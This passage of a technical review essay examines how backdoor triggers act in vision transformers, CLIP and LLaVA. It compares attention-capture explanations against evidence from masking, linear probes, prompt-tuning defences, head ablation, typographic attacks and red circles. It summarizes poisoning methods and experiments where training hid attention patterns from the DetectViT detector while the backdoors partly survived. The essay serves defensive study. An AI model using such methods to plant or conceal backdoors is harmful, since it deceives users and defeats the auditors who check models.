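For patch triggers, the answer follows almost directly from the design of the experiments. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) pasted a small square onto photographs without changing any other pixels, and concluded that the square was "the sole reason for misclassification". But the misclassification also required a poisoned model, since the unpoisoned models never gave the attacker's label for the triggered photographs.

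It is less obvious whether a heat map can locate the responsible region. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the published version of this work, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues tested this with a hidden-trigger attack. The poisoned images, 0.05 percent of the training set, looked normal and had correct labels. The trigger, a 30-by-30-pixel square, appeared only in the test images.

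For each test image, the researchers made a heat map for the model's predicted label. They used Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks and GradRollout, a gradient-weighted form of attention rollout, for the transformers. They then covered the brightest region with a black square the size of the trigger and ran the model again. The table gives the results in percent. CaiT is a transformer with extra attention layers for the class token, and PatchConv is a convolutional network that uses attention to combine its final features.

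| Model | Attack success, uncovered | Attack success, covered | Clean accuracy, uncovered | Clean accuracy, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| ResNet18 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 55.4 |
| ResNet50 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| PatchConv | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| CaiT | 81.6 | 31.0 | 81.7 | 74.2 |

Each attack success rate is an average over ten pairs of source and target categories. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per category, so each rate is based on about 500 images. On ViT-Base, covering the highlighted region reduced the number of successful attacks from about 307 to 82. On ResNet50, covering the region increased the number by about 12.

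The black square can't explain much of the drop on ViT-Base, because covering the brightest region of clean photographs lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points. In the examples that Subramanya and colleagues show, the ViT also predicted the correct label again once the trigger was covered. For the remaining 16.4 percent, the brightest region may have missed the trigger or included only part of it.

The trigger also changed ResNet50's output, so it influenced that model even though the brightest region of the heat map was somewhere else. The researchers used different mapping methods for the two kinds of network, so the contrast could come from the method as well as the architecture. They also note that earlier studies located triggers in convolutional networks when the trigger was visible in the training images.

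Covering one region is less effective when the trigger has no particular location. WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, succeeded on 41.8 percent of images with ViT-Base. Covering a random region lowered this to 39.6 percent, and covering the highlighted region lowered it to 36.0 percent. The highlighted region therefore contributed more than a random one, but most of the trigger's effect remained when it was covered.

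### A trigger can light up without any change in attention

In these experiments, Subramanya and colleagues froze all of the network except the last linear layer, which turns the class token's final state into category scores. Every attention weight for a triggered photograph was therefore the same before and after poisoning.

The heat map could still change because GradRollout multiplies each attention weight by a gradient. If z is the final state of the class token, the score for category c is

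s = w · z + b

where w and b are the last layer's weights and bias for that category. The gradient of this score with respect to an attention weight a is

∂s/∂a = w · ∂z/∂a

Poisoning changes w but leaves a and ∂z/∂a unchanged. Suppose one head gives 5 percent of its attention to the trigger and 5 percent to a patch of the real object. With the original last layer, the target score increases at a rate of 1 as either attention weight rises. After poisoning, the rate is 8 for the trigger and still 1 for the object. The product of attention and rate therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.40 for the trigger and stays at 0.05 for the object. The trigger now appears much brighter than the object, although neither patch receives more attention than before.

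A bright trigger in such a map is therefore evidence that the trigger influenced the output, but not that poisoning redirected attention to it. The unmodified backbone may already have given the trigger a lot of attention, or only an ordinary amount while passing on information that the new last layer weighted heavily. Comparing the raw attention weights on the trigger with those on the same patch of the clean photograph would distinguish these cases. Redrawing the map for the target category with the original last layer would also show how much of the highlighting came from poisoning.

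Convolutional networks can also acquire a backdoor with most of the network frozen. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) trained thousands of poisoned models to compare the effects of a trigger's size, position and colour. In ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, it trained only the last layer and the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between the convolutional layers. Backdoors worked in all three networks under some settings. In AlexNet, an older network, the attack success rate was close to zero when it trained only the last layer, but the backdoor began to work when it trained the final three layers.

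A network's last layer can only use what the earlier layers pass on. In the three newer networks, filters learned from ordinary images already carried enough information about a plain coloured square to support a backdoor, apart from any help from the rescaling. Abad and colleagues are unsure why AlexNet differed, but suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, may have contributed.

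### The same attention can lead to different labels

An experiment on CLIP shows even more directly that attention to a trigger is not enough to produce the attacker's label. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) poisoned CLIP's ViT-B/32 with several attacks, using "banana" as the target label. One of their comparison methods was a linear probe, a new classifier trained on the embeddings of clean images. The probe replaces CLIP's matching of images to text embeddings but does not change the image encoder, so the attention weights for a triggered photograph stay the same.

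The table gives the attack success rate, then the percentage of triggered photographs labelled correctly. The last row shows the researchers' own defence, which changes the encoder's computation.

| Version of the poisoned model | BadNet (patch) | Blended | BadCLIP (optimised patch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.69 / 10.36 | 98.52 / 1.05 | 99.83 / 0.18 |
| Linear probe | 3.05 / 28.02 | 5.52 / 14.94 | 99.70 / 5.64 |
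| Repulsive prompts | 0.05 / 58.94 | 0.02 / 53.27 | 2.76 / 53.90 |

With the linear probe, the BadNet trigger almost never produced "banana", even though the encoder processed the trigger the same way as before. So whatever attention the trigger drew was not enough to produce that label.

The trigger still reduced accuracy substantially. The linear probe gave the correct label for only 28 percent of the triggered photographs, compared with 58 percent for an unpoisoned CLIP on photographs with the same trigger. Losing the right label and giving a particular wrong one may have partly different causes. A trigger that displaces the photograph in the embedding can make the model lose the right label, but which wrong label it gives depends on what the trigger adds to the embedding and how the last step converts the embedding into a label.

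The BadCLIP attack still worked under the linear probe, probably because Liang and colleagues had optimised its trigger to resemble a banana in embedding space. A classifier trained on real bananas would then make the same mistake as the text comparison. The two BadCLIP figures for the probe add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't both be right for the same test, but each indicates that the trigger still dominated.

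Song and colleagues found another sign that a backdoor can depend on the final comparison between image and text. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (2026) reports that a triggered image's embedding lies close to the target caption but far from other captions with the same meaning. A clean image's embedding lies close to its own caption and to others with the same meaning. The paper calls the triggered image's pattern shallow matching, where "shallow" describes the match with the text, not the network's early layers.

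If the trigger made the encoder represent the image as a banana in general, the embedding should also match other descriptions of bananas. A match with only one specific caption suggests that training associated the trigger with that text. Capturing attention could help the trigger influence the embedding, but it doesn't explain why the embedding is close to that caption and not to its paraphrases.

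### Is attention the route?

In one sense, a trigger always acts through attention in a ViT that reads its output from the class token. The class token starts out the same for every image, and the small networks between the attention layers process each token separately, so information about any patch can reach the class token only through attention. If the class token gave no weight to the patches in any layer, the model would produce the same output for every image.

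It is still unclear whether a trigger needs an unusual amount of attention to cause the wrong output, or whether its value vector can cause the error at an ordinary attention weight.

He et al. traced the effects of patch triggers in CLIP mainly to attention heads and used this result to build defences. One repairs the affected heads' contributions to the embedding, and another rejects images that affect too many heads. They report that the defences are effective, which supports the view that these heads carry much of the trigger's effect.

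However, a head's contribution depends on both its attention weights and the value vectors, so repairing the contribution can't show which of them the trigger changed.

The same problem arises when researchers switch off whole heads. In language models, *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) found that removing about 3 percent of the attention heads reduced the attack success rate by more than 90 percent. If poisoned vision transformers behave similarly, a backdoor could depend on a few heads while the rest process the image normally. But it could depend on those heads because of where they attend, what they pass on, or both.

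He and colleagues found that triggers covering the whole image mainly affect the MLPs, which is also compatible with these triggers acting through attention. An MLP acting on the class token can amplify information about the trigger only after attention has brought that information to the token. The attention pattern could be quite ordinary, particularly if every patch contains a little of the trigger.

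### Separating the weights from the content

A more decisive experiment would run the model on the same photograph with and without the trigger and save all attention weights and value vectors. It would then rerun the triggered image with the clean image's attention weights. If the attacker's label disappeared, the backdoor depended on the change in attention, and if the label stayed, the content in the value vectors was enough to produce it. The reverse test would keep the triggered image's attention weights and replace its value vectors with the clean ones.

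The two tests may not fully separate the effect of attention weight from the effect of content, because the two are multiplied together. Suppose a patch in the clean image has an attention weight of 0.02, and its content raises the banana score by 1 per unit of weight. With the trigger, the weight is 0.6 and the content raises the score by 10 per unit.

| Attention weight | Content | Contribution to the banana score |
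|---|---|---|
| clean, 0.02 | clean, 1 | 0.02 |
| triggered, 0.6 | triggered, 10 | 6.0 |
| clean, 0.02 | triggered, 10 | 0.2 |
| triggered, 0.6 | clean, 1 | 0.6 |

Restoring the clean attention weight removes about 97 percent of the trigger's contribution, and restoring the clean content removes 90 percent, so the full effect depends on both. An experiment that restored only the attention could therefore lead readers to conclude that attention alone explains the attack, even though the attack would also have failed without the trigger's content.

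Replacing the attention weights in every layer with clean ones would also change the value vectors in later layers, which depend on the attention in earlier ones. Testing one layer at a time would show where the change in attention matters. Flattening the weights is a simpler test, which researchers have used on language models that take images as input, but it also changes how the model processes the rest of the image.

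### Reducing the trigger's influence inside CLIP

Zhang and colleagues' defence comes closer to an experiment on attention, because it changes how the encoder processes an image while leaving the trigger fully visible. It keeps CLIP's original parameters fixed and adds 50 learned tokens, called prompts, to most of the layers. The prompts make up 0.27 percent of the parameters.

The researchers train the prompts to classify 16 clean photographs per category correctly. The same training also minimizes the cosine similarity between the class token in each of these layers and the class token in the original poisoned model. The researchers expect the prompts to preserve features that help identify the objects and suppress the rest, including those that respond to the trigger.

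On BadCLIP, the defence cut the attack success rate from 99.83 to 2.76 percent, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 61 to 62 percent. It also raised the share of triggered photographs that the model labelled correctly from 0.18 to 53.90 percent, close to the 55.34 percent of an unpoisoned CLIP. Since the defence left the original parameters unchanged, the patch tokens must still have carried enough information to recognise the photograph, but the trigger had kept that information from determining the output.

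The attention maps changed as well. In the researchers' example, the last layer of the poisoned model attended strongly to the trigger. With the prompts, it still attended to the trigger, but no longer excessively. We would expect this change if captured attention caused the wrong label, but it would also happen if the prompts first weakened the trigger's features and attention to it fell as a result.

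The added prompt tokens compete with the trigger for attention, but this alone can't favour the photograph over the trigger. For a given query, softmax reduces the weights of all existing tokens by the same factor when new tokens are added. If the trigger had ten times as much attention as a patch showing a bird's head, it still has ten times as much after the prompts are added. The ratio can change only in later layers, once the prompts have altered the tokens and therefore their queries and keys.

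The experiments also suggest that what the extra tokens learn matters more than how many compete for attention. Ordinary prompt tuning, which trains the tokens only to classify clean photographs, failed to stop the attack. When training included the second aim, as few as five prompts per layer reduced the success rate of every tested attack to below 5 percent.

The defence changes much more than the response to the trigger. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are hard for image classifiers, accuracy fell from 30.80 to 16.84 percent for the model poisoned with BadCLIP. The prompts must have suppressed some features that CLIP needs for unusual photographs. Because of these other changes, we can't conclude that the trigger's smaller share of attention caused the fall in attack success.

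Zhang and colleagues themselves argue that CLIP is vulnerable because it learns many features that a particular task doesn't need, which a trigger can exploit. This explanation gives attention no special role. They found that small changes to an image moved the embeddings in CLIP's deeper layers more than in those of a ViT trained only on ImageNet. Captured attention could be one result of this sensitivity, but a trigger could also exploit it through the content of the tokens.

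### Can a backdoor work without captured attention?

Backdoors work in convolutional networks, so they don't require attention in general. A more relevant test for vision transformers is to remove attention while keeping most of the architecture. Subramanya and colleagues did this with ViT-Small by replacing self-attention with a layer that mixes the patches using weights learned in training. These weights are the same for every image, so a trigger can't increase its own weight and can affect the output only through its content.

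| Attack | Success with self-attention | Success with fixed mixing |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 69.0 | 54.4 |
| Hidden trigger | 56.2 | 37.4 |
| WaNet | 27.4 | 20.4 |

Removing self-attention reduced the average attack success rate from 50.9 to 37.4 percent, so roughly three quarters of the success remained when there was no attention to capture. The 13.5-point drop is only a rough estimate of what attention contributes, because the researchers had to train the altered model from scratch and its clean accuracy was 5.5 points lower.

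They also installed these backdoors by changing only the last layer. The results therefore measure how well each unpoisoned network passes on information about a trigger, not how strongly it could learn to respond if poisoning changed all its layers. The difference between architectures may be smaller in that case. The ResNets that Yuan and colleagues poisoned reached success rates above 90 percent with a white square.

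The comparison across published architectures had similar results. ResMLP, which has no attention, had an average attack success rate of 26.0 percent over the three attacks, compared with 57.6 percent for ViT-Base and 39.8 percent for ResNet50. But the ranking depended on the trigger. With WaNet, the convolutional VGG16 had the lowest rate, 12.8 percent, and ResMLP's 27.8 percent was close to CaiT's 29.3 percent.

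Evidence from ordinary vision transformers also counts against the claim that captured attention is necessary for the wrong output. Yuan and colleagues' blended triggers worked on DeiT-T even though its attention maps looked almost normal, but those maps may not have come from the poisoned model. Karayalçin and colleagues produced the attacker's label without a trigger in the image by adding the right vector to the class token. This shows that the later layers don't need to attend to a trigger once the class token carries its information.

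### Can training hide the effect on attention?

Huang and colleagues tested whether backdoors could still work if training penalised the two attention patterns DetectViT checks for, high overlap and high entropy variance. The results are percentages, except for BadVision's clean performance, which is a score for how well the captions agree with human ones.

| Attack | Penalised pattern | Attack success | Triggered images detected | Clean performance |
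|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | none | 100 | 100 | 83.04 |
| BadViT | overlap | 99.84 | 100 | 81.67 |
| BadViT | both | 100 | 100 | 40.66 |
| BadCLIP | none | 99.99 | 100 | 61.39 |
| BadCLIP | overlap | 99.96 | 100 | 61.06 |
| BadCLIP | both | 14.93 | 0.32 | 61.42 |
| BadVision | none | 99 | 96 | 85.40 |
| BadVision | entropy variance | 35 | 0 | 85.20 |
| BadVision | both | 11 | 0 | 83.00 |

The paper claims too much when it concludes that the two patterns are "unavoidable fingerprints" of backdoors in vision transformers and that hiding them destroys the attack. When training penalised only the entropy variance, BadVision still succeeded on 35 of 100 triggered images. The detector flagged none of them, and the captions for clean images were almost as good as before.

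BadCLIP became much weaker when training penalised both patterns, but it still succeeded 14.93 percent of the time. About 373 of the 2,500 triggered photographs produced "banana", while the detector flagged only 8. A model choosing among 1,000 categories would rarely give that answer by chance.

The other two attacks provide less evidence about whether the patterns are avoidable. BadViT remained fully detectable in every version, and its clean accuracy collapsed when training penalised both patterns. This conflict is unsurprising because Yuan and colleagues designed the trigger to draw attention. TrojViT doesn't change the encoder, so the penalties had no effect and the results were identical in every version.

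These tests support a connection between attention and attack success, since making the attention patterns look normal greatly weakened two of the attacks. But a penalty also makes training harder, which may explain some of the lost success. A failed attempt to train an undetectable backdoor doesn't prove that no such backdoor exists. Huang and colleagues also cite an attack that Wang, Wang and Jing (2025) call "attention-imperceptible" in their title, so other researchers are already trying to reduce the visible effect on attention.

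Normal scores also don't mean that the trigger received a normal amount of attention. On clean images, the highest average overlap in the banana model was 0.88. If every head gave the trigger 10 percent of its attention, about five times an even share among 49 patches, and the weights on the other patches varied as they do in a clean image, the overlap would rise only to about 0.92. The surviving attacks may therefore still have depended on some extra attention to the trigger, spread or limited in a way that the two scores didn't detect.

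### When the trigger is part of the scene

In all of these experiments, someone has added a pattern to the image. The trigger in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* is instead a visual concept the model has already learned, so any unaltered photograph that contains the concept can activate the backdoor.

Captured attention is much harder to define for such a trigger, because an unpoisoned model may also attend strongly to the same object, for good reasons. The backdoor could leave the attention unchanged and alter only how the model interprets the concept, much as a new last layer can change the label without changing any attention weight.

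If the trigger is a dog that belongs in the photograph, an attention map centred on the dog looks the same as one from a model that is working properly. Covering the dog would test whether it influenced the output but would also remove real content, so a change of label wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for DetectViT, which can't defend against backdoors that respond to natural features instead of an added pattern.

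## Do written words and drawn marks have a similar effect in CLIP?

A handwritten note can change CLIP's label for an object, even if nobody has poisoned the model or computed a special pattern. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) named this a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The Decoder reported two of their examples, in which CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because of a note with the word "iPod", and a dog for a pizza because of the word "pizza".

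Goh and colleagues found that some neurons in CLIP respond both to a thing and to text about it, which likely explains the effect. According to OpenAI, one neuron responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank. The team studied a ResNet version of CLIP, so the effect doesn't require a vision transformer.

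A misleading word in a photograph doesn't always determine the label CLIP gives it. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, on about 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words. Depending on the model, 50 to 61 percent of the photographs got the correct label, and 31 to 46 percent got the label matching the written word. By contrast, the banana trigger produced its label on 99.99 percent of images.

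*SCAM* (2025) pairs photographs of real handwritten notes with photographs of the same scenes without them, so a drop in accuracy can be attributed to the writing. The average drop across 99 vision-language models was 26 percent, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots.

### Finding the heads that attend to text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the encoder that pass information about a written word to the class token. They printed a wrong category name on each photograph in a 100-category subset of ImageNet, then trained linear classifiers on the class token at every layer to identify either the object or the word. Object accuracy rose gradually with depth. Word accuracy stayed low in the first half of the model, then rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99 percent in every model tested. Word accuracy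 generally rose after an attention layer and fell after an MLP, so the researchers concentrated on the attention heads.

They next printed text across the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs that had contained very little. For each head and photograph, they computed

(class token's attention to the text patches) / (class token's attention to all patches)

Summing this share over the photographs gives the head's typographic attention score. On a 14 by 14 grid, two rows hold 14 percent of the patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly would average 0.14. Most heads in ViT-B showed no preference for the text area. A few, all in the second half of the model, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word became easy to read from the class token only after the layers that contain these heads.

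In the highest-scoring head, in layer 6, the class token also gave more of its attention to the patches as a whole, and less to itself, when the picture contained text. Given one photograph with added text and one without, picking the one with the higher total attention to patches would identify the one with added text about 89 percent of the time. The ordinary photographs with high totals contained watermarks or copyright tags, so some of the apparent mistakes were correct detections of text.

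DetectViT would miss this signal, because it ignores the class token's weight on itself.

### What happens when the heads are switched off?

Hufe and colleagues tested the heads in order, starting with the highest score, and added each one to a set if switching it off improved accuracy on photographs with words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row hadn't helped. They switched off a head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, and the patch tokens still received its output.

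The table gives accuracy in percent on the 100 ImageNet categories. In the last column, all heads are active, but a text detector has found the words and blurred them.

| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary photos, before / after | Photos with a wrong word, before / after | Wrong word blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.36 / 75.00 | 46.94 / 66.84 | 68.52 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.76 / 79.52 | 51.90 / 72.22 | 75.12 |
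| ViT-H | 24 | 83.74 / 83.40 | 54.08 / 75.34 | 79.98 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.24 / 82.58 | 46.70 / 68.76 | 79.56 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.06 / 84.72 | 61.90 / 78.64 | 80.84 |

In ViT-B, the printed word reduced accuracy by 27 points, and switching off 8 of the model's 144 heads restored 20 of those points. Across all five models, switching off heads restored 60 to 73 percent of the lost accuracy. Hufe and colleagues report that they switched off 4.5 to 10.1 percent of each model's heads. However, their totals for the larger models imply 12 heads per layer, and these models have 16, so the true shares for those models are closer to 3 to 8 percent.

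The heads also mattered for real notes. Switching them off raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on the RTA-100 collection and by 9 to 31 points on another set of photographs with sticky notes.

In every model, blurring the words restored more accuracy than switching off heads, most clearly in ViT-G. Some of the words' influence must therefore pass through heads that the search left active or through the patch tokens. Blurring restored most of the lost accuracy, and it is the closest test in this literature to covering a trigger. Hufe and colleagues blurred the words completely, so their test doesn't show whether accuracy would recover gradually or suddenly as the blur increased.

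The heads are useful when the text is relevant. On a word-recognition test with a short list of candidate words, removing them lowered ViT-B's accuracy from about 56 to 25 percent and ViT-bigG's from about 75 to 54 percent. A backdoor's response to its trigger doesn't help the user, so removing it wouldn't take away a useful ability.

### Changing only the attention weights

Few of the backdoor experiments changed the attention while leaving the trigger in place. Hufe and colleagues did this for text, keeping the words in the picture. In the selected heads, they fixed the class token's attention weight on itself at α and scaled its weights on the patches to add up to 1 − α.

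Raising α weakened the effect of the word, and lowering it strengthened the effect. For one photograph of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the original model gave "banana" a probability of 96.8 percent, while the modified model gave "firearm" 75.4 percent.

This is better causal evidence than an attention map or most of the evidence on backdoors. It shows that the word's influence passes through these heads' attention to the patches. It doesn't show that the text needs an unusually large share of that attention, because raising α reduces the weight on every patch by the same factor. Capping the text's weight at what an ordinary patch receives would test whether it does.

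In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) moved all of the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself in heads selected for their response to text. As a control, they did the same in 20 random sets of heads, each of the same size and from the same late layers. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on photographs to which an image editor had added misleading text.

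| Model | Selected heads | Random heads, average | Random heads, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The choice of heads matters on average, but the best random sets did surprisingly well, perhaps because they happened to include some of the text heads. In ViT-bigG/14, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected set. Random sets also hurt performance on ordinary photographs much more than the selected set did, by 4 to 12 points on average.

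### Do the heads respond to words or to lettering?

A head can give text a lot of attention without passing on what the text means. For this reason, Liu and colleagues criticise the ranking by attention weight in *Dyslexify*. Their own score, which both of their 2026 papers use in some form, takes a direction in a head's output space and asks how much the output in that direction would change if the attention score of patch j rose slightly. The answer is

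aⱼ (vⱼ − m)

where aⱼ is the patch's attention weight, vⱼ measures how far its value vector points in the chosen direction, and m is the attention-weighted average of v over all tokens. A patch with 60 percent of the attention gets a score of zero if its content is merely average. A patch with 10 percent of the attention and content 5 units above average gets 0.5. Heads in which text patches account for most of the positive scores count as text heads.

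In the July paper by Liu and colleagues, selecting heads this way improved accuracy on photographs with words by an average of 6.1 points over their rerun of *Dyslexify* with the same small amount of data. The advantage over the results published by Hufe and colleagues was about 3 to 8 points on the three shared collections. Using content as well as attention therefore seems to identify better heads, but many useful ones could already be found from attention weights alone.

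The July paper also shows that suppressing a few heads is enough to reduce the effect of written words. On RTA-100, ViT-H/14 labelled 53.4 percent of the objects correctly with all heads active. Suppressing four heads raised this to 66.5 percent, and suppressing 15 raised it to 76.3 percent. Suppressing 24 gave 75.9 percent, no improvement over 15.

In the November paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the real words with scrambled letter shapes and scored the heads again. The ranking was almost the same in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). These heads seem to respond to the look of writing, readable or not. The word's meaning must come from exactly what the heads pass on and how later layers process it. The linear-probe test on poisoned CLIP models likewise showed that attention to a trigger doesn't determine the predicted label.

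In ViT-B/16, even a plain or blank strip at the edge of the picture gave a fairly useful ranking. Liu and colleagues conclude that this smaller model's text heads overlap with heads that attend to borders in general. In ViT-H/14, the text heads were more specific to writing.

### Red circles

Written words add a competing label, while a drawn circle can change which part of the photograph the label describes. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) drew a thin red circle at each candidate location, each on a separate copy of the image. They then used CLIP to find the copy that best matched a text such as "an image of the right ear of a dog". CLIP had not been trained for this task.

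On photographs of birds with labelled body parts, CLIP's ViT-L/14 matched 58.2 percent of the names to the right points when the points were circled. Cropping the image around each point gave 25.5 percent, and guessing gave 8.2 percent. The researchers also tested longer descriptions of people and objects. For appearance-based descriptions of people in the RefCOCO+ collection, circles led to the right box 63.9 percent of the time and crops 50.1 percent. For objects other than people in RefCOCO, where descriptions can include relations such as "left", circles reached 39.9 percent, while a cropping method with handwritten rules for such relations reached 47.1 percent.

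Circles worked better than arrows, squares or crosses. Red was the best colour, averaging 36.4 percent on the bird task against 32.4 to 34.3 percent for the others, but the results varied more with circle size than with colour.

The effect depends heavily on the model. ViT-B/32, the type of encoder in the banana model, matched only 19.1 percent of the names. A ResNet version of CLIP matched 30.6 percent, so this effect doesn't require a vision transformer either.

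A circle also has its own associations in CLIP. Shtedritski and colleagues asked CLIP to classify 1,000 synthetic faces using positive, neutral and criminal descriptions. Adding a red circle raised the share labelled as criminal from 63.9 to 80.9 percent in the largest model and from 14.8 to 29.5 percent in ViT-B/32. This is hard to explain if the circle only directed the model to the face. The researchers suspect that the training data contained police footage and missing-person reports with circled people.

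Shtedritski and colleagues write that the circle directs CLIP's attention, but their evidence is which text or image CLIP chooses as a match, and this measures influence in the sense used here. A newer test also measures influence. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found that the class token attends disproportionately to the object in the centre. With a red circle around an off-centre dog, dog-related concepts reappeared when the researchers broke the embedding down into concepts. This shows that the circle changed the embedding, but not whether the class token's attention shifted to the dog or the dog's patches passed it different content at about the same attention weight.

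### SigLIP, a newer encoder

There is little evidence on SigLIP, a more recent image encoder of the same general kind as CLIP. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, drawing red boxes around the objects changed SigLIP's result on the What'sUp dataset by only 1.30 points.

Both papers by Liu and colleagues studied the effect of written words in the SigLIP encoder inside Gemma 3, a model that answers questions about images. This encoder has no class token, so they set the whole output of the selected heads to zero. With the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, this raised accuracy on the easiest set of photographs with misleading words from 49.91 to 52.27 percent. In the November tests, zeroing the selected heads worked clearly better than zeroing the same number of random heads only on the hardest set. SigLIP may have specialised text heads, but these results don't show that a small group of them has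 nearly as much influence as in OpenCLIP.

### How CLIP learned the associations

CLIP learns to respond to written words without anyone planting a trigger. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) traces this response to training captions that repeat words visible in the image, which the encoder can match more easily if it learns to read. Because this skill is general, any word can pull the embedding towards its own meaning, whereas BadCLIP's training tied one pattern to one subject.

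The origin of the red-circle effect is less certain. Shtedritski and colleagues searched 6 million images from a collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data. They used a classifier to select the 10,000 images most likely to contain drawn annotations, checked these by hand, and found 70 that did. That is about 0.001 percent of the images searched, although the classifier may have missed some. BadCLIP's poisoned pairs made up 0.3 percent of its much smaller training set. At the rate of 70 in 6 million, CLIP's 400 million training pairs would include about 4,700 annotated images, which is a far smaller share than BadCLIP's poisoned pairs but roughly three times as many examples.

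Models trained on more data generally responded better to circles, which fits this explanation. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 was an exception. It matched 33.9 percent of the bird parts after training on 2 billion image-text pairs, while the original CLIP version matched 47.9 percent after 400 million. The researchers suspect that a filter for attractive pictures had removed many annotated ones. Training a model with and without annotated images would show whether they cause the effect, but it would be expensive.

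### A few heads or nearly all?

In ViT-B, most heads did not attend preferentially to text, and switching off eight heads undid most of the damage. This looks very different from the complete hijacking of nearly all heads that Huang and colleagues reported for patch triggers. If one of the 12 heads in a layer shifted its attention to a word, it would affect only 11 of the 66 pairs of heads, so DetectViT's overlap score might hardly change.

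However, the two lines of research measured different things. Huang and colleagues recorded where every head attends, while Hufe and colleagues searched for heads whose removal helps. A trigger that draws attention from all the heads may still depend on only a few, as He and colleagues' results suggested. No study appears to have computed DetectViT's scores for photographs with words, or a typographic attention score for a backdoor trigger. No one seems to have measured even which heads respond to red circles.

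### How much of the photograph still counts?

The OpenCLIP models still named the object correctly about half the time when the picture contained a misleading word. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the poisoned CLIP almost never did when the picture contained the BadCLIP trigger. By this measure, the optimised trigger overrides the photograph much more often than a written word does.

The contrast arises partly because the triggers are stronger, since nobody optimised the sticky notes or trained the model to respond to them. The simpler BadNet trigger also left more of the photographs correctly labelled than BadCLIP's did. With both words and triggers, the encoder keeps a good deal of information about the object. Hufe and colleagues recovered it by switching off attention heads, and Zhang and colleagues by adding prompts.

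Red circles seem to preserve the most information about the rest of the image. They did better than crops on most of the tests, and Shtedritski and colleagues think this is because a marked image keeps the surroundings that a crop discards. They inferred this from accuracy and didn't test whether changing the surroundings changed the embedding.

A direct comparison would add the banana trigger to one copy of each photograph and the written word "banana" to another, then run both copies through the same poisoned encoder. The word is a natural control because the trigger already resembles a banana to the clean model. Nobody seems to have published this test with both attention weights and embeddings measured.

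## What happens when the encoder feeds a language model?

Some larger models that answer questions about pictures also use CLIP's image encoder. In LLaVA-1.5, a CLIP ViT-L encoder divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into 576 patches. A small network called the adapter, or projector, turns the encoder's vector for each patch into a visual token, which has the same format as the language model's word tokens. The language model then processes the general instructions (the system text), the visual tokens and the user's question as one sequence, and writes its answer one token at a time.

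The language model predicts the next word from the last token in the sequence, which attends to everything before it. In each head, that token's attention weights on the system text, the image, the question and any words already written add up to 1, so a trigger can take attention from the rest of the image, as it can in a stand-alone encoder, and also from the text. LLaVA's "attention map" can mean either the encoder's attention between patches or the language model's attention to the visual tokens. Research on backdoors in these models mostly measures the second.

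### A backdoor in the encoder or in the combined model

BadVision changes only the encoder. Huang and colleagues detected it both by masking the image and by comparing attention heads. Liu and Zhang (2025) designed the attack, described in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, to make the encoder's output for any triggered image resemble its output for a target picture. With LLaVA's encoder, triggered images had an average cosine similarity to the target of about 0.85, compared with 0.29 for ordinary images in the unmodified encoder.

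The language model then writes a fluent caption of the wrong scene. In one example, LLaVA described a parked bus as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa. The target appeared in the caption for 100 percent of triggered images in all five collections tested. Across eight tests of visual understanding, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6 percent. On two of these tests, LLaVA still answered nearly 35 percent of the questions correctly, but more than a third of those questions were yes-or-no, and on these it did little better than guessing. Its accuracy on open-ended questions was 14.73 percent.

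The backdoor also worked in the larger LLaVA-13B without any further training. The language model itself can be working normally when this happens. It may divide its attention between image and text as usual and describe the features it receives, which depict something other than what the image shows.

Other attackers poison the examples used to fine-tune the combined model. Fine-tuning often freezes the encoder and trains only the adapter, or the adapter and part of the language model. The encoder's attention for a given triggered image is then the same before and after poisoning, so if the backdoor changes attention, the change must occur in the language model.

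### How a trigger takes attention from the question

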